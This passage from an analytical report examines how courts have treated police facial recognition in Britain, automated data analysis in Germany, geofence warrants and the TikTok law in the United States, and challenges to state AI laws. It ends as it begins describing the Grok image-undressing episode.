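3. The software compares that template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, officers get an alert.
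4. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether anyone should approach the person. If there is no match, the software deletes the passerby's template at once.

A low threshold causes more false alerts, while a high one misses more wanted people. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July of that year, according to the two judges in the later case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

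Longer watchlists also produce more false matches, because every face on the list is another chance of a mistake. The National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. It falsely matched about one passerby in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. The Met's lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025, while South Wales Police had used lists of 400 to 800.

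Facial recognition alerts have become much more reliable. In South Wales in 2017 and 2018, 208 of 290 alerts were false. In London between January and early September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces. None of the Metropolitan Police's 453 alerts in the rest of that year were false, and 12 were false between January and early October 2025. Officers never approached the person in four of those 12.

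The Met scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests, according to its annual report. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police mounted cameras on fixtures such as lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. These figures don't show how many of the arrests police would have made without facial recognition.

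### What the polls asked

In 2019, a year before the first ruling, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned a YouGov survey of about 4,100 adults. Seventy percent thought police should be allowed to use facial recognition in criminal investigations, but 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances.

The Met prefers a higher figure from the London mayor's policing office, which oversees the force. The office found that 85% of respondents supported using live facial recognition to locate serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves. Almost everyone wants police to find such people, but support might have been lower if the question had mentioned that watchlists can also include suspected shoplifters and that the cameras scan thousands of uninvolved people for each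 arrest.

Support also varies by race. In a national survey that the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes published in 2025, 39% of adults were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black adults. John Hart Ely thought judges had the best reason to overrule a majority in this kind of situation.

### What was unlawful in South Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the police cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defense exhibition three months later. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him. He sued under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. British courts apply Article 8 through a 1998 statute.

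Under Article 8, a public body that interferes with someone's privacy must act "in accordance with the law" and proportionately. The first requirement means that published rules must be clear enough to prevent officials from deciding on a whim. The High Court rejected Bridges's claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal, which sits between the High Court and the UK Supreme Court, unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

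The main defect was that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to put the cameras. One police document allowed the force to list suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought this last category could cover anyone who interested the police. On where the cameras could go, the force's lawyer could find only a statement that it had used them at all types of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which described past use without setting any limit.

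The force had also written its data protection assessment on the mistaken basis that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.

The remaining defect concerned bias. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. An officer testified that he had seen no racial bias, and 98.5% of the people in the false alerts he reviewed were white. But the judges pointed out that he didn't know the race of the people who had walked past without causing an alert. The 1.5% of false alerts involving people who weren't white would be three times their share of the crowd if they made up 0.5% of it, but far below their share if they made up 10%.

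The manufacturer refused to release details of the faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software had no unacceptable bias. Although the judges found no clear evidence that it was biased, they ruled that the police had broken the law by failing to check.

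Similarly, a public health service that used the medical adviser couldn't rely solely on the company's assurance that the adviser worked equally well for everyone. A patient could win a case against the service without proving that the adviser worked less well for some people.

### What the first ruling allowed

The High Court had held that police did not need a new statute to use the cameras because their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime gave them the power. Bridges did not dispute this on appeal.

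The Court of Appeal also found the cameras proportionate on the two occasions when Bridges was present, because their potential benefits were great and their effect on him was minor. His lawyers wanted the judges to count the effect on everyone else present, but the judges refused, reasoning that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too.

This approach compares a benefit to the whole community with the harm to one person, which would badly distort a case about a widespread risk. Suppose the medical adviser saves 5,000 lives a year and has 50 million users, with a yearly chance of one in a thousand of a failure that kills five million of them. Counting every user gives 5,000 expected deaths a year, which cancels the whole benefit. This approach would instead weigh the 5,000 lives saved against one user's yearly risk of one in 10,000, which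 might seem acceptable. The judges accepted that it might be right to count everyone if a claimant challenged a general policy instead of two particular uses.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the court granted a declaration formally stating the points on which Bridges had won, and South Wales Police did not seek to appeal. The force paused its use of the cameras and later resumed it.

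### Shaun Thompson and the rewritten policy

On February 23, 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother. The brother was wanted for breaking bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

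Thompson sued that May with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Carlo had decided not to attend a protest at the king's coronation because the Met had announced it would use facial recognition there.

In June, the Met asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed its policy. It had decided on the review in March, after the misidentification but before the lawsuit. It conceded that parts of the existing policy were unclear. It published a new policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson to settle the original claim, so the judges never ruled on the policy under which officers had stopped him.

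An AI company could change what a lawsuit is about in the same way, by releasing a new model before trial. Thompson's case took 23 months from filing to judgment, longer than many AI models stay on the market.

The September 2024 policy allows police to use the cameras in three situations. They can look for wanted or missing people at a "hotspot", protect a major event or vital infrastructure, or look for a listed person where specific intelligence suggests that person is likely to be.

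The dispute was mostly about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 meters across and scores each one on how many crimes occurred there over three years, how much harm they caused and how many days they occurred on. A hexagon can qualify as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. A senior officer must also decide that each use of facial recognition is proportionate before authorizing it.

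### Broad rules and arbitrary ones

Thompson and Carlo argued that these rules let police set up cameras almost anywhere busy. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them could cover 85% of London. After the Met objected that he had included places such as gardens and the Thames, he looked only at roads and paths and got 62%. The Met estimated that hotspots cover 25% of London and that the parts where it could physically place a camera cover 7.6%.

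These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Met's 7.6% is a share of all the land in London, including back gardens, while Utley's 62% is a share of its roads and paths. If streets take up about the same share of land inside hotspots as outside them, the Met's figures imply that roughly a quarter of London's streets are within a hotspot. That figure is more relevant than 7.6% to someone worried about walking past a camera.

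Holgate and Farbey thought none of these figures mattered and refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that a rule is arbitrary if its use depends on an official's whim, so a rule can be broad without being arbitrary. A policy that allows cameras in most of a city could be clearer than one that allows them only in the busiest tenth. Whether police have too much power is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to raise.

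The claimants also objected that police could identify hotspots partly from "operational experience". The judges held that this meant the Met's collective knowledge of crime in London, not an individual officer's hunch. They contrasted the policy with earlier British stop-and-search powers, which let officers search people without suspecting them of anything. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against those powers in 2010.

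The judges' reasoning about adding names to watchlists is weak. The claimants complained that police could put someone who lived and committed crimes in southwest London on a watchlist in the northeast. The policy links some listed people to the crimes common in a hotspot, but police can add anyone wanted by the courts to any hotspot list. The judges replied that these extra names caused no further intrusion on innocent people, as long as the list could find somebody. But the laboratory's results, described earlier in the same judgment, show that a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches. Each added name makes officers slightly more likely to stop the wrong person, as they did with Thompson.

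### Protest and discrimination

Articles 10 and 11 of the convention protect free expression and peaceful assembly. Both sides agreed that the same test of clarity applied to these rights as to privacy, so Carlo's claim about protests failed for the same reasons as the privacy claim. The judges noted that officers must consider whether cameras would discourage people from demonstrating, but did not decide whether the Met had been right to use the cameras at any particular protest.

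The judges held that Thompson and Carlo's lawyers had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. The claimants had not relied on the equality duty, although it had helped Bridges win. The judges also had unchallenged evidence that the laboratory's tests found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, the laboratory did find more false matches among Black people.

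Results on the street are less reassuring. According to the Met's annual report, eight of the ten people in false alerts in the year to September 2025 were Black. If half the people who passed the cameras had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people in ten false alerts about one time in 18. About one in seven Londoners is Black, so the share of passersby was probably lower than half, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Police may have used the cameras mostly in areas with large Black populations, but the claimants complained about that too. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the system is biased, though they would have supported a stronger argument than the one the judges heard.

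The judges also refused to consider Carlo's evidence about political support for the cameras and opposition to them, calling it irrelevant. They said the court's task was to resolve legal questions and leave political and social choices to others. Judges usually say this about public opinion, and it doesn't prove that opinion had no influence on them. But the Court of Appeal's ruling for Bridges shows that majority support did not guarantee a win for the police.

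### What the narrow claim left undecided

The most important open question is whether the Met's use of the cameras is proportionate. The Court of Appeal suggested in 2020 that judges might count the effect on everybody when someone challenges a general policy. Thompson and Carlo brought such a challenge but did not ask the judges to weigh the policy's harms against its benefits, so it is still unknown whether judges would give millions of brief scans more weight than a single scan.

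The judges also did not decide whether the Met had reused the same watchlist in different places, as the records seemed to show, because the claim concerned the policy, not how police applied it. They declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject speculative, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon. The media law blog Inforrm argues that the policy mainly addresses mobile cameras and will need amending as permanent ones spread.

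Thompson has said he intends to appeal, according to Inforrm. In February 2026, the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, finished consulting the public on new rules for police use of biometrics. In June, Big Brother Watch was urging the Met to stop using the cameras until Parliament passed a law, SC Media reported.

### Restraint or permission

As soon as the Court of Appeal ruled, lawyers disagreed about how much Bridges had won. Tomlinson (2020) called the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology and considered it important for regulating state surveillance. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called it a narrow victory.

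The ruling probably improved how police use facial recognition. Before it, South Wales Police had no published limits on where it could use the cameras. The Met's 2024 policy specifies whom officers can put on a watchlist and where they can use the cameras. Holgate and Farbey tested that policy against the defects the Court of Appeal had identified. The Met also commissioned independent tests for bias, as the earlier judges had wanted South Wales Police to do. The fall in false alerts is harder to attribute to the courts, because the software improved and the Met raised its match threshold during the same period.

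The rulings did not reduce how many faces police scan. South Wales Police scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in 50 deployments during 2017 and 2018. The Met scanned 1.7 million in 130 deployments over eight months from September 2024. The 2026 win also gave police a useful argument. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the judgment a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

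The Met expanded its plans within months. In June, Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quoted Rowley's warning that policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology". In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. In November, the Met began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers use their mobile devices to identify people on the spot, the campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported.

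But much of this would probably have happened without the 2026 judgment. The Met made live facial recognition fully operational in January 2020, before the Court of Appeal had ruled on it. Croydon's permanent cameras were in place before the April judgment, and the government had announced plans in January 2026 to increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to 50. The judgment removed a legal obstacle to an expansion the police and the government already wanted.

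On this evidence, the courts made police write better rules but did little to limit how widely they use the cameras. The police could satisfy the Court of Appeal by rewriting their own policy, without needing a new law from Parliament or giving up the technology. If a court required the health service to publish clear rules for the medical adviser, officials could likewise comply in a few months, while the number of patients using it might keep growing.

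### Germany requires a statute

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been stricter about who must write the rules. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police search and combine their databases automatically. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year with software from Palantir, an American data company. Hamburg was not yet using its law.

German police had lawfully collected most of this information. The court held that combining it was still a new intrusion, because software can link scattered records into a profile of someone and reveal connections that no officer had suspected. The records also cover witnesses, victims and others who have done nothing wrong. The judges added that self-learning systems could make the intrusion more serious, since people may be unable to trace how they reach their results.

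They held that police may use automated analysis, but the intrusion must be proportionate to the reason for it. A statute that lets police run any kind of analysis on almost any data must require an identifiable danger to something very important, such as a person's life. The two states had allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring such a danger. A statute can let police use the software for less serious reasons if it limits the data and methods more tightly.

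The judges struck down Hamburg's provision at once. They let Hesse's police continue under temporary restrictions until the end of September 2023 to give the state parliament time to replace its law. The parliament passed a new law that summer, and the police kept the software. As with national identity systems, the law that nobody yet relied on, here Hamburg's, fared worse, although in this case the police were the ones relying on the technology.

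In October 2024 the same court ruled against parts of the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office that covered storing suspects' data in a shared police database and secretly watching people who had merely been in contact with a suspect. Again it let police keep using these powers, with restrictions, while parliament rewrote the law. By then civil liberties groups were fighting newer state laws on automated analysis, and in 2025 one of the groups challenged Bavaria's.

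If existing law set no real limits on a public health service's use of the medical adviser, a German court would therefore probably send a dispute about it back to parliament. Legislating would take longer than rewriting an internal policy, and elected politicians would have to debate the limits in public. But a parliament that likes the adviser could still authorize it, as Hesse's did with Palantir's software.

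### A search for everyone near a bank

American police have used phone records to look for unknown suspects. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after apparently talking on a cell phone outside. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The US Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), described how this one worked:

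1. Google provided anonymous location data for every phone on its system that had been within 150 meters of the building in the 30 minutes before or after the robbery.
2. Police narrowed the list, and Google provided two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including places outside the circle.
3. Police narrowed it again and got three people's names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

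The data came from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the Court first had to decide whether getting this data was a search. In 2018, it had held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The government argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had voluntarily given the information to Google.

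The Court held in June 2026, by six votes to three, that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, reasoned that even a short period of location data can reveal a visit to a doctor, a lover or a political meeting. She also rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services, since phones are "indispensable to participation in modern society". The vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan and the other two liberals, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

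The ruling had limited practical effect. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. It sent the case back to the appeals court, which must decide whether police had good enough grounds for each of the three steps and described each one precisely enough. Police can still obtain location data with a valid warrant. Google had already put an end to these searches of its records, which no court had done. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

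### What each court let continue

| Ruling | Legal problem | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, 2020 | Unclear limits on watchlists and locations, and inadequate checks on privacy and bias | Live facial recognition under clearer police policies |
| High Court, 2026 | None in the Met's policy | Live facial recognition under that policy |
| German Constitutional Court, 2023 | Statutes allowed far-reaching data analysis without a serious enough reason | Hesse's system, with temporary limits, until parliament changed the law |
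| US Supreme Court, 2026 | None decided, but obtaining phone locations is a search | Searches with a valid warrant |

None of these courts permanently banned a technology, and the claimants who won did not have to prove that it did more harm than good. All four cases were about what the police could do, so they are better precedents for a lawsuit against a public health service than for one against the adviser's maker.

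People's dependence on Aadhaar helped the Indian government to keep it, whereas in *Chatrie*, Americans' dependence on their phones was a reason to protect them from the government. The ruling took nothing away from phone users. If tens of millions of people told the medical adviser about their illnesses, American judges would probably use similar reasoning to make police get a warrant before reading those conversations. A warrant requirement would protect patients' privacy but wouldn't protect them from a faulty update.

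## Laws against a popular technology: TikTok and state AI laws

In most of the cases so far, plaintiffs asked a court to restrain a technology that a government wanted to use or allow. With TikTok, Congress restrained the technology, and the company asked the courts to block the law. The US Supreme Court refused, but the president did not enforce the law and the app kept running. AI companies have since challenged state AI laws on similar grounds, with mixed results.

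### A law aimed at one app

TikTok shows users a personalized stream of short videos. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, had operations in China, where the law requires it to cooperate with the state's intelligence work. In August 2020 President Trump tried to use an executive order to ban dealings with ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the ban because he had exceeded the emergency powers Congress had given him.

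Congress then acted itself. The House voted 352 to 65 for a TikTok law in March 2024, and the Senate passed a package containing it by 79 to 18 in April. The Supreme Court, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), described how it worked:

1. From January 19, 2025, app stores and hosting companies could not distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States.
2. The ban would lift if ByteDance sold the American business and the president determined that the sale had ended Chinese control. The new company could not cooperate with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm or share data with it.
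3. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress.

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The outcome of such cases depends heavily on the level of scrutiny, or how much the government has to prove. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

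### Why TikTok lost

The justices unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case. Because the law regulated who owned a company and not what anybody said, they assumed that the First Amendment applied without deciding whether it did. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the goal of keeping Americans' data from China was unrelated to the content of the videos. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment plainly applied. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test but thought the law was justified anyway.

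The government also feared that China could secretly alter what Americans saw. Justifying the law on that ground would come much closer to regulating speech, and the Court avoided relying on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, and the Court did not find that China had ever done so. The justices still gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and considerable respect to the government's judgment on national security, as the Court often had in wartime. American judges had dismissed fears about the Large Hadron Collider as speculative, but in TikTok's case Congress had made the prediction, so the company had to show that the prediction was unreasonable.

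The app's popularity even counted against it. The Court mentioned TikTok's 170 million American users again and again, because more users meant more data for China to collect. (Pew Research Center's surveys imply a number closer to 115 million adults and teenagers.)

If Congress barred new versions of the medical adviser until an independent laboratory had tested them, the TikTok ruling would help the government defend the law, because the TikTok law was also a conditional ban based on a prediction. But the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision, and an American company with no foreign owner could argue that the reasoning about China does not apply to it.

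### Opinion on the ban

Pew Research Center's *Internet Topline* (2025) gives the results of four surveys that asked whether the US government should ban TikTok.

| | March 2023 | Fall 2023 | Summer 2024 | February–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50% | 38% | 32% | 34% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Not sure | 28% | 35% | 39% | 33% |

Support for a ban had fallen sharply before the case reached the Supreme Court and hardly changed after the ruling. In early 2025 the public was almost evenly divided, so the justices had no clear majority to follow or defy. The share of adults using TikTok rose from 21% in 2021 to about 37%, according to *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026). Millions of people evidently used the app without firmly opposing a ban. Polls on use of the medical adviser might likewise be a poor guide to how people would react to a law against it.

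### Five orders not to enforce

Enforcement of the law was already in doubt on the day the Court upheld it. *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025) reports that President Biden, whose term ended three days after the ruling, had said he would not enforce the deadline, and that Trump had promised a deal to save the app. TikTok went offline that weekend but returned before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

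On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law until April. He issued similar orders in April and June and two more in September. The law allowed one extension, and only if a qualifying sale was under way. Axios' *TikTok lawsuit* (2026) points out that no such sale was under way when he issued the first order. In the last of the five, *Executive Order 14352* (2025), Trump also promised that the department would never penalize companies for having carried TikTok since the ban took effect.

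This differed from the evasion in Vanberg's model, where a government keeps a measure that a court has struck down. The justices had upheld the law without ordering anyone to do anything, which left enforcement to others, so Trump was disregarding Congress more than the Court.

No lawsuit changed this. In March 2026 two software engineers who owned shares in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful. A former ByteDance employee joined them later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argued that they had sued too late and lacked standing, because shareholders generally can't sue over harm to a company. In July the court left those objections to the judges who will hear the whole case, and by mid-November it had granted no relief. Because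 the law was meant to protect the whole country, it is hard for any one person to show that non-enforcement injured them.

### The sale

ByteDance transferred the American app to a joint venture on January 22, 2026, just over a year after the original deadline (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026). The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to receive 15% each, according to a company memo that Fortune (2025) described. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and affiliates of its existing investors got 30.1%. ByteDance and these affiliates together hold half of the venture, though many of ByteDance's investors are American.

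The venture has a seven-member board with an American majority. Under Trump's order, it controls the algorithm and decides what content to remove, an American company stores users' data, and security partners monitor software updates and retrain the algorithm. The people suing allege that ByteDance still owns the algorithm, runs the shopping and marketing businesses and has a seat on the board. If they are right, the deal may breach the ban on cooperating over the algorithm. The administration treats the matter as closed. In July 2026 its lawyers concluded that federal agencies could use TikTok again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

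### Whether popularity saved it

Trump presented the rescue of TikTok as a popular cause. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that he was "saving TikTok from going dark", and his order cited the millions of Americans who enjoy the app every day. When the sale closed, he wrote that he was "so happy to have helped in saving TikTok", as Interactive Brokers' *TikTok Avoids US Ban As ByteDance Seals Majority American-Owned Venture* (2026) reports. Axios called the delay politically expedient.

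But Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020, when about 100 million Americans already used it, so its popularity can't be the whole explanation. He had other reasons to want a deal. Some of the buyers had helped raise money for his campaign or invested in his family's businesses, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). The sale also needed China's approval while the United States and China were negotiating over trade. TikTok's popularity probably mattered mostly because it lowered the political risk of not enforcing the law. Few voters would punish a president for leaving the app available, and Congress did not try to force him to act.

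The law still led ByteDance to give up most of its stake and accept conditions on data and software that it might otherwise have avoided.

A ban on the medical adviser could fail in the same way if only the attorney general could enforce it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting states or injured patients sue as well, since a president can't make them drop their lawsuits. Trump's order called any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the TikTok law an encroachment on his powers, but he based this on the law giving enforcement to the attorney general.

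### The attack on state AI laws

There is no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. The order did not itself cancel any state law, and six months later states were increasingly passing new ones, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

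Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. But an executive order can't preempt a state law on its own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out, and Congress failed to pass a comprehensive AI law in 2025. The commerce argument is also hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. If Congress passed a statute expressly overriding state AI laws, judges would have to apply it, and many state safety rules could disappear quickly. Until then, the free speech argument is probably a greater threat to state laws.

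| State law | Main claims against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013: summaries of training data | Compelled speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | Judge refused to block it in March 2026; the law is in force during xAI's appeal |
| Colorado SB 24-205: discrimination by AI systems | Compelled speech, interstate commerce, equal protection | Court paused enforcement; by May 2026 a replacement bill dropped key duties |
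| Minnesota: ban on "nudification" tools | Free speech | Judge refused to block it in 2026 |
| Montana: undisclosed AI in political advertisements | Free speech | Judge blocked enforcement in September 2026 |

Colorado's law required companies to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination when AI helps make decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law compelled speech, discriminated by viewpoint and regulated interstate commerce (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

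The Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in results between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Katyal, following Ely, wanted courts to protect minorities from biased algorithms, but here the government used the equal protection clause to attack a law meant to protect them.

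AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that a federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law and that a replacement bill would remove the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delay the law until January 2027. The lawsuit was not the only reason for these changes, since Colorado's governor and attorney general already had reservations about the law. Still, a company may be able to weaken a safety rule without winning a final judgment if its lawsuit leads legislators to rewrite the rule.

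The Minnesota law bans technology that makes fake nude images of people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) called the law too broad, but reported that a judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that a federal judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favored the state. Charles's *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Montana lost a case about political advertising. Courts protect political speech most strongly, so that ruling is weak evidence of how they would treat a law on medical software.

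### Safety disclosures as speech

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI easily established standing because it had published only a limited summary and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. People who think a safety law is too weak can rarely show an injury like this, so constitutional lawsuits tend to loosen these laws or leave them unchanged.

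Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, reasoning that it probably regulated commercial speech because it gave buyers information for comparing AI products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since the evidence might show that the law demanded more than consumers needed.

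*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a judge might apply to a law requiring disclosure. Judges usually start with strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say. For commercial speech, they may use an intermediate test, as Bernal did, which asks whether the law directly serves a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The easiest test to pass, named *Zauderer* after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Most disclosure laws survive this test.

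The choice matters for two laws aimed at more serious dangers. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still treated challenges to these laws as a future possibility, and they expected the AB 2013 appeal to influence how judges handle such challenges.

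Two earlier defeats for California suggest how such a challenge might go. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed content. The same court blocked a law that required online services to report on risks to children, because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content. An AI company could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion.

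These cases suggest that a state could more easily make the medical adviser's company publish facts than judgments. It could probably make the company publish how often the adviser had recommended a wrong dose in tests, but it would have more trouble requiring an estimate of the chance that an update would kill millions. A compulsory warning about catastrophe would be even harder to defend. Courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger and the warnings were therefore controversial. By that reasoning, disagreement among experts about a risk makes it harder for a state to require a company to mention it.

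One serious argument for protecting companies is that a government able to dictate what they say about their own models could make them endorse its views on race, elections or disinformation. That argument is much weaker when the law requires companies to disclose facts about how a product works. Courts protect commercial speech partly because consumers benefit from information, so it would be strange to use that protection to withhold information from them. Strong protection could also threaten ordinary rules on drug labels and financial reports.

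The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, urged the Supreme Court to strike down the TikTok law. But it later sided with California against xAI and argued that companies control what the public knows about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also backed the state, as did 28 scholars and civil society organizations (*X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

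### Model outputs as speech

A rule that stops a company from releasing an untested model need not compel it to say anything, but free speech would still be an obstacle if the model's answers were protected. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

The case for protecting chatbot output rests partly on people's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. A government that could freely control chatbots could stop them from criticizing it. Developers also make choices about what a model will discuss and how, somewhat as editors do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression.

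On the other side, nobody at the company chooses or even sees most of the sentences a model writes. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such decisions to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, that its chatbot's output was speech. The law also regulates many things people do with words. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose can't escape a malpractice claim by calling the advice an opinion.

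It seems more sensible to protect political answers and regulate medical ones as part of a service than to treat every output alike. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a question about whether a vaccine mandate is justified.

The level of scrutiny would then decide who loses when nobody can measure the risk. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to children. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court struck down the law, writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Under the lighter test in the TikTok case, a reasonable prediction was enough. A law that forbade the medical adviser to discuss certain treatments would probably face the stricter test. A law that required safety testing of every powerful model, regardless of the model's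 answers, would have a better chance of getting the lighter one.

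## Lawsuits against generative AI companies

A court can restrain an AI company without a law written for AI, by applying older, general rules about privacy, negligence or nuisance. These rules apply to chatbot makers just as they do to newspapers and cement plants. A Dutch judge restrained an AI company this way in March 2026, and by the end of the year about ten American states had asked their own courts to do the same.

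### The order against Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available in an app, on its own website and inside X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures they found there, and many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

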